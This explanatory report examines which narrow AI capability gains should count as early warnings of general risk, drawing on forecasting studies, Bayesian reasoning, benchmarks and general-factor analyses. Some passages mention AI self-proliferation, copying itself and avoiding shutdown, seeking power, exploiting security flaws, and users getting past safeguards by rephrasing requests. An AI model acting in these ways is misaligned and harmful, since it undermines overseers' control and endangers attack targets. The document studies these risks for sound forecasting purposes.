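# Which narrow AI capability gains should count as early warning signs of general risk

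## What makes a narrow gain a warning sign?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve unevenly. A new system may be far better than the last at mathematics, programming or biology, but little better at anything else. Researchers, AI companies and governments follow such gains closely because some may come shortly before abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. Other gains are not a sign of wider progress, and the history of AI has clear examples of both kinds.

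When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the press asked whether computers could now outthink people. Kendra Pierre-Louis said the answer then was mostly no in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026). In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional at the board game Go, by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that specialists had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

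DeepMind then built a more general program, AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It began with random moves and the rules of the game and improved by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it was stronger than any human at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played a hundred games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. The same learning procedure worked for all three games, which was new, but the team trained a separate copy for each one. Plaat points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. These were some of the largest and most surprising gains in the field's history, but none of the programs could do anything except play games.

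In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Unlike the gain in Go, which brought no other capability with it, this gain in programming came with a dangerous one.

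### The terms

A *narrow capability jump* is a large, fast improvement by AI systems at one kind of task. A *dangerous capability* is one that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as finding and exploiting security flaws without help. The dangerous capabilities listed in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, include weapons development, cyber-offence, deception, manipulation, AI development and "self-proliferation", which means an AI system running and sustaining further copies of itself. *General risk* is the chance that AI systems have, or will soon have, dangerous capabilities in several fields.

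An *early warning sign* is an observable result that raises the probability of a later danger and leaves time to act. A working attack on a real power grid would be strong evidence of danger, but it would come too late to be a warning. Forecasters similarly distinguish *leading indicators*, which move before the change they are meant to show, from *lagging indicators*, which move after it.

Lagging indicators are good enough for some purposes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments can tie help for displaced workers to observed job losses and wages, provided the disruption takes years and the means of delivering that help already exist. For security, it recommends acting on demonstrated abilities. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone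 sells it. Records of past harm are also incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the common databases of security flaws typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that read and produce text, including computer code. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the main stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as medical text.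 In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. This method suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can often check the answer.

Developers then test the model on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the score of about 90% that human experts reach.

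The main difference from the game programs is that a language model uses one set of weights for poetry, algebra and computer security, while AlphaZero needed a new set for each game. Training a language model on one subject can therefore change its performance in others, though it doesn't always. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system may pass very hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. Reinforcement learning also rewards particular kinds of success, so a jump in mathematics may reflect little more than heavy training in mathematics.

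Before treating a narrow gain as a warning, evaluators need to establish that the model's ability has improved, because a score can also rise when the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions. GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had been trained on some of the questions.

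### Three reasons to expect wider danger

If a narrow gain is real, one reason to worry is that it may share a cause with other gains. If a developer trains a larger model on more data, mathematics and hacking may both improve, though neither depends on the other. A higher mathematics score is then a sign that hacking may have improved too.

To support this reading, researchers need scores from many models in many subjects, including dangerous ones, and the models that do well in one subject must also be the ones that do well in the others. Scores that rise together over the years are weak evidence, because almost any two things that grow with time will correlate. Researchers also need to know what the developer changed. A jump that follows a larger pretraining run fits a shared cause much better than one that follows months of reinforcement learning on competition problems. AlphaZero, which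 practised only one game, is the extreme case of such narrow training. Even if harmless and dangerous abilities do rise together, the harmless score gives no advance notice unless the dangerous task is harder and so takes models longer to master.

The narrow ability may also be a component of the dangerous one. An attack on a computer network, for example, has stages, and the later ones cannot succeed unless the earlier ones do. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an AI system that reaches a stage completes it 90% of the time, except for one weak stage that it completes 10% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in about 7% of attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.1). Improving the weak stage to 90% raises that to 59%. If two stages had been weak at the start, the same improvement in one of them would have raised the success rate from 0.7% to only 7%.

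The same benchmark gain can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what is still missing. Sarma and colleagues argue similarly that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields may be very close to general ability or very far from it, because so much depends on the remaining 20%. To show that a gain matters for this reason, testers need to break the dangerous task into stages, measure the success rate for each, and then test whether the whole task became easier when the component improved. Without that last test, the claim that a skill is "part of" an attack is only plausible. If the component arrives before the other parts, this route is the most likely to leave time to act, because testers know which missing stage to watch.

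Lastly, a gain may speed up AI research and so bring forward every later system, including dangerous ones. According to Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?*, automated AI research could accelerate the arrival of models that are better at cyberattacks or at helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evidence of a speedup has to show how much sooner a team gets a result with the AI system than without it. A coding score cannot show this, because a project may be held up by a lack of computing power or good ideas. AI companies hold most of the relevant records.

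### How far a sign should move an estimate

All three reasons lead to claims of the form "if this, then probably that". Probability theory has a standard rule for weighing such claims, Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* express how likely the danger seemed before the sign appeared, and the *posterior odds* express how likely it should seem afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the sign if the danger is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not coming.

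Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI systems will have dangerous capabilities in several fields within a year. A new result then appears, of a kind seen in 80% of dangerous cases and 40% of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. A result seen in 80% of dangerous cases but only 5% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 16, and would instead raise the odds to 16 to 9 and the probability to 16/25, or 64%.

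The same sums are easier to see with a thousand imagined cases, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 safe:

| | Sign common in safe cases | Sign rare in safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases that show the sign | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Safe cases that show the sign | 360 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of danger when the sign appears | 80 of 440 (18%) | 80 of 125 (64%) |
| Chance of danger when it does not | 20 of 560 (3.6%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |

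Both signs appear in the same share of dangerous cases. They differ only in how often they appear in safe ones, which discussions of a striking new result tend to leave out. The analyst needs to ask both whether a dangerous system would be able to do this and how often systems that are not dangerous can do it as well. Superhuman chess is a poor warning sign because safe systems can often do it. Programs on ordinary desktop computers have beaten the best human players since the mid-2000s, and they can do nothing else. The likelihood ratio of a chess result is therefore close to 1, and the estimate should barely change.

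When a sign that usually accompanies danger does not appear, the estimate of danger should fall. In the bottom row of the table, it falls from 10% to between 2% and 4%. It stays above zero because the sign never appears in one out of five dangerous cases.

If two independent signs each have a likelihood ratio of 2, their ratios multiply to 4 and the 10% estimate rises to about 31%. But two mathematics benchmarks are not independent. A model that does well on one will probably do well on the other, whatever else is true of it, so the second result adds little. Jackson and colleagues find that most quantitative models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

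Getting the percentages is harder, because nobody has a record of even ten such cases. Jackson and colleagues describe how analysts can update a risk estimate as they receive benchmark results, findings from deliberate attacks by testers, and reports of real incidents. Their starting figures depend heavily on expert judgement, which is slow to collect and open to bias. A likelihood ratio for an AI warning sign is therefore an informed guess, even if the posterior calculated from it looks precise. The rule is still useful for ranking signs, because people who cannot agree on a number can often agree that one result is much rarer among harmless systems than another.

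The ratio also leaves out how early the result arrives. A result with a ratio of 4 that arrives a year before the danger may be far more useful for preparing than one with a ratio of 16 that arrives on the same day and only confirms the danger.

### Capability and risk

Even a strong sign of a dangerous capability does not show how much harm will follow. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". The harm depends on who has access to the system, what they intend, what safeguards are in place and how well their targets can defend themselves.

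Mythos Preview shows how much the risk from the same capability can vary. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the improvements that made the model better at exploiting security flaws also made it better at repairing them. Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of industry partners, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. The risk would have been much greater if Anthropic had published the weights for anyone to download, because a developer cannot recall published weights and users can strip out the safeguards more easily. Safeguards on a closed model are also imperfect, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

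Some analysts combine these factors into an expected loss by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage when one does. If there are ten attempted attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If a better AI system doubles the chance of success to 4% but its developer's safeguards prevent three-quarters of the attempts, the expected loss falls to $5 million. Without the safeguards, it would rise to $20 million, or more if the system also drew in attackers who previously lacked the skill.

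Test scores still deserve attention alongside attackers and defences, because developers can measure a model's capability before they release it. Access can change in a day, through a theft or a decision to publish. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security policy to respond mainly to demonstrated capability, though they acknowledge that real-world obstacles decide whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

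## How have researchers tried to choose warning signs in advance?

A warning sign is most useful if people agree on it before it appears, because after a striking result anyone can argue that the task was easier than it looked. Researchers have tried to name signs in advance, although some doubt that people could generally agree on any sign.

### The fire-alarm dispute

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

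Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. But everyone hears the alarm and knows the others have too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky argued that people would see signs of AGI before it arrived, but that these signs would always be open to dispute and no alarm would ever settle the matter.

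Part of the argument is that even the people closest to past breakthroughs failed to foresee them, so outsiders had little chance of doing so. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

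Yudkowsky also argues that people are bad at judging how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Reaching a milestone is therefore partly evidence that it was easier than people thought. Researchers mostly learned from Deep Blue's victory that a program could play chess without techniques that carry over to other tasks. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo a stronger sign because DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go. This selection effect makes a sign more common among harmless systems than people expect, which moves its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule towards 1.

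The computer scientist Oren Etzioni gave an older example in Stanford HAI's *Directors Conversations Oren Etzioni* (2020). In the 1950s, a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and some people concluded that human-level intelligence was close.

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious but rejected the rest of the argument. Grace (2021) pointed out that real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants seated among actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Groups more often escape danger gradually, as one person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and concern builds. Grace thought public action on the ozone layer had grown this way. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences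 led to bans on the chemicals responsible, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate.

Grace also observed that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm, and an institution tells everyone to leave when it sounds. People can set this rule without looking frightened, because nothing is burning at the time. An institution could likewise commit to acting on a particular AI result before anyone has achieved it.

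Later events have partly supported both of them. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has passed several of the milestones people once proposed, including chess, Go and creating art, without broad agreement that AGI was near. Yudkowsky predicted this. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in 2026 without waiting for broad agreement about AGI. Only the people who will carry out a rule made in advance need to agree to it, and the rule can cover a single dangerous ability instead of general intelligence.

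### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article, Etzioni, a sceptic about AI risk, proposed four "canaries" for human-level AI, named after the birds that coal miners carried as an early warning of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…”* reprints the article with a critic's comments. Etzioni left out victories at games because human teams had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also left out the full Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation, because he thought a machine able to pass it would already have human-level intelligence.

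One canary was a limited version of the Turing test. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do, and Alexa had no answer. Within about three years of the article, chatbots could handle such questions and hold long conversations on difficult subjects. They have since gone further and passed a five-minute version of the full test, which Etzioni thought would come too late to be a warning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat with a person and a model at the same time, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

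Self-driving cars were another of Etzioni's warning signs, though he would count only driving at a human level. Waymo now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This warning sign has appeared on the streets that Waymo serves, but someone who wants a car that can drive anywhere could reasonably say that it hasn't appeared yet.

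The evidence on AI doctors is also mixed. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared family doctors with a Google system called AMIE in text consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on most measures of quality. But Etzioni's description of the job also included consulting other doctors and coping with unforeseen circumstances, which a typed interview with an actor hardly tests.

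The last canary was the automatic formulation of learning problems, which means deciding what to learn, setting targets and collecting the right data. AI agents now write training code, prepare data and run experiments, but people still usually choose the goal. This canary is the hardest of the four to judge because Etzioni described no test for it.

So one canary has clearly collapsed, and whether the others have depends on how strictly one reads them. Etzioni set no scores and did not say who should act. He wrote that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines. The critic replied that, by Etzioni's own account, human-level AI would not be far away once the canaries began to collapse, and that it was naive to expect preparation to be so easy. If preparation takes many years, as it could, waiting for a canary to collapse would be a mistake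 even if the canary gave a valid warning.

### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Etzioni relied on his own intuition about which abilities come first. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way for a group of experts to state and debate such intuitions. The organisers choose an event to watch for and ask the experts for milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know first-hand. For example, a machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and the organisers can turn each limit into a milestone.

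The experts then draw a graph of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, though the group can adopt a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would allow progress on many others, and the bottlenecks, which must be passed to reach something important.

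Suppose a group drew such a map for attacks on computer networks. "Understands unfamiliar code" might have arrows to finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, so it would be a canary because it leads to several other capabilities. "Moves between machines unnoticed" might have only one arrow, to "controls the whole network", but it would still be a canary if no other path led there. If someone found another path, such as stealing an administrator's password, moving between machines unnoticed would stop being a bottleneck and lose most of its value as a warning sign.

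Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. They took their milestones from interviews in which 25 experts, from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, had described what held current methods back. But they drew the map's arrows alone, without the group discussion meant to be the method's strength, and they called the map "far from definitive".

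They drew three candidate warning signs from their map. The first was the ability to split an input into separate, reusable parts, so that a system could apply an idea such as "the larger one" to any pair of objects. They supposed that grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation all depended on this ability. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third was the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

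These canaries would have been hard to monitor. Language models soon showed good grammar and then strong mathematical reasoning, both of which are easy to test. But researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has the right kind of internal representation, so nobody could have confirmed that the first canary had appeared before the abilities it was meant to warn of. An observable milestone, such as success at one stage of a cyberattack, would suit the method better. Cremer and Whittlestone expected narrower, near-term questions to give more certain results.

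They acknowledged other limits. A poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several milestones, and a newly discovered arrow can change which ones matter. A wrong map could draw attention away from the real danger, and a good one could help developers reach the dangerous ability sooner. They still preferred a low bar for calling something a canary, because money spent on a false alarm is usually a smaller loss than a missed danger. The method also assumes a delay between the canary and what follows, but the arrows show only order, not time. The researchers accepted that "very rapid progress" might follow some canaries, and left adding timescales to the graphs for later work.

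### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting short-term events. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that estimate. The answers form a tree whose branches show the forecast if each event does or does not happen.

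The interviews produced 75 questions, which the researchers ranked by *value of information*. This is the amount by which a forecaster expects to revise an estimate on learning the answer. Call the present forecast *p* and the revised forecast *q*. The size of the revision is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A forecaster works out D once for the case where the event happens and once for the case where it doesn't, and then averages the two, weighting each by its probability. The researchers divide the result by the most that the forecaster could possibly learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether extinction will occur:

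maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

One superforecaster's answers show how the measure works. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1% but would raise it to 10% if a certain event happened, and gave that event a 0.5% chance. The left column below gives those figures, and the right column gives figures for an invented event that is far more likely but would change the forecast only slightly.

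| | Rare event, large revision | Likely event, small revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 0.5% | 50% |
| Forecast now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Forecast if it happens | 10% | 0.12% |
| Forecast if it does not | about 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Share of maximum value | 25% | about 0.25% |

The rare event scores a hundred times higher because half of the total risk this forecaster predicts comes from the few futures where it happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). If the event doesn't happen, the forecast falls by half.

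After a first round of filtering, McCaslin and colleagues put a short list of questions to eight sceptical superforecasters, whose average estimate of the risk was 0.25%, and to eleven concerned experts, whose average was about 17%. These are some of the average scores, as shares of the maximum:

| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, free movement or similar | 3.55% | 1.26% |
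| By 2030, AI passes a demanding Turing test set for a public bet | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people against everyone's intentions, and the response does not reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts find it very hard to make AI safe, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
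| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently safe in its aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The sceptics learned most from actual harm and also gave some weight to expert warnings about extinction-level pathogens. The experts learned most from evidence about whether developers could control AI systems' goals. Neither group learned much from the Turing test, the only plain capability milestone in the table.

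The samples were too small to rank the questions exactly, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. For example, the first event in the table averaged 3.55% across eight people, but about 3.1 points of that came from the one person in the worked example, whose score was 25%. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The evidence for the interview method is firmer. For events due by 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

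The measure also ignores warning time. An accident that killed a million people would persuade many sceptics, but too late. The outcome being forecast here was human extinction, and a gain in hacking skill might barely change that forecast yet still be excellent evidence that large cyberattacks are coming.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an eight-week *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their estimates.

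Participants looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Yet the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

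Progress in many other AI capabilities was a weak crux, as were near-term economic effects. This is probably because the two groups already agreed about long-run capabilities. Both gave around a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen then, and when, so they could learn little about their dispute from a new benchmark record. But both groups found it highly informative to learn whether their own peers would change their minds, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that people look to one another before they react.

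### Tests built to detect general ability

François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to design a test on which a narrow gain would be hard to achieve. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at any one task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce it. He thought a better measure was how efficiently a system learns new tasks. The ARC tests, later called ARC-AGI, are based on this idea. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

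A good score on one version of the ARC test did not guarantee a good score on the next. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved about half of the first set of puzzles but only 3% of a harder set in the same format. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then replaced the static puzzles with small games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. When it released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

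By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The result therefore depends partly on the software around the model, including how the model receives the game and keeps notes. Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

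In the same months that the ARC-AGI-3 score rose, AI systems also solved long-open problems in mathematics and computer science. But the ARC-AGI-3 score makes the change look more sudden than it was. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. The gain was faster than that trend, but far less abrupt than the rise from almost zero to 70% on ARC-AGI-3. A test that every model fails cannot show improvement until models begin to pass, and then the score may rise sharply.

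ARC-AGI-3 also gave no advance warning of at least one dangerous ability. The leading models had scored under 1% on it only weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking.

The test also does not clearly separate one leading model from another. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Epoch AI found the two roughly level on its index. Two models are too few to show whether ARC-AGI-3 measures anything that other benchmarks miss. To test this, researchers would need to identify models that do unusually well on ARC-AGI-3 for their overall level and check whether those models are also unusually good at other unfamiliar tasks.

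## Do AI systems' scores in different subjects rise together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so they have something like an overall level of ability. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79).

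Some of the agreement between scores in different subjects comes from comparing old models with new ones, because GPT-2 (2019) will score below Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) on almost any test. A useful warning sign also has to distinguish a model from others released around the same time.

### How researchers extract a general factor

A *general factor* is a single number per model that accounts for much of its score on many different benchmarks. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

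To look for a general factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. *Principal component analysis* then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If all its weights are positive and it accounts for most of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), one number per model summarizes the table well.

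The size of the first component depends on the correlations. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, its share of the total variance is

share = [1 + (k − 1) r] / k

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026 had an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% expected if every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for 1/12, or about 8%.

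A large first component therefore mostly means that the correlations are high and does not explain why. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component of human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, and that psychologists still dispute whether a single mental ability underlies it.

### How strong is the factor?

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three, which it called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. Zhu cites another study that found eight. The number depends on which tests and models a team includes and on its rule for deciding when a factor is big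 enough to count.

Newer studies mostly find one large factor, sometimes with a second, smaller one. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which tested whether researchers could predict missing scores instead of running every benchmark.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
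| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, about 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Two dimensions; every benchmark has a positive weight on the larger |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor, 79% of variance |

Part of the general factor reflects the fact that newer and larger models are better at everything. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. When Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. In an earlier analysis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) removed the part of each score that a model's scale predicts, and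 the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The link between subjects weakened in both cases but did not disappear, so a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in one subject tends to be ahead in others.

The factor also helps predict performance on harder tasks from performance on easier ones, as a warning sign must. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found, across about 100 public models, that a few underlying dimensions account for performance on standard benchmarks. Results on simpler tests accurately predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

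*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that even many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. To interpret a safety score, readers need to know how much of it could have been predicted from the model's general capability.

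### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a full table, but most models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible total. They borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers, and it became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It predicts each score with a logistic curve:

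score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This is possible because some models are tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, and model B scores 50% on the hard one. The method will rate B as more capable, even though B never took the easy one.

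The index's units are arbitrary. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has fitted it with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code:

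| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

When a model's ECI rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises by 10 percentage points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI, even though the underlying improvement is the same. A large jump on one benchmark may therefore reflect only how steeply its scores rise with ECI, so comparing jumps in different subjects requires a common scale.

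Progress on this scale has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among earlier models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The record went from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the trend had continued, the best score in early November 2026 would have been about 168 (90% prediction interval: 164 to 174). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of this range. This is a strong result but weak evidence of a new acceleration, especially because Epoch AI changed its method in the same month.

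Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could give early warning of an acceleration. They simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and with a moderate amount of noise in the scores, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if it detected every real acceleration, its likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. An alarm would therefore raise a 10% estimate that progress has sped up to at most about 23%, which is enough reason to investigate but not to assume an acceleration.

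### What the general factor leaves out

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for about 81% of the variation in results. The exceptions differ by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

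Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a second component in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In this larger table, which had more missing scores, the first component accounted for about half the variance. The second was small and only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at multi-step computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this as a description of Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

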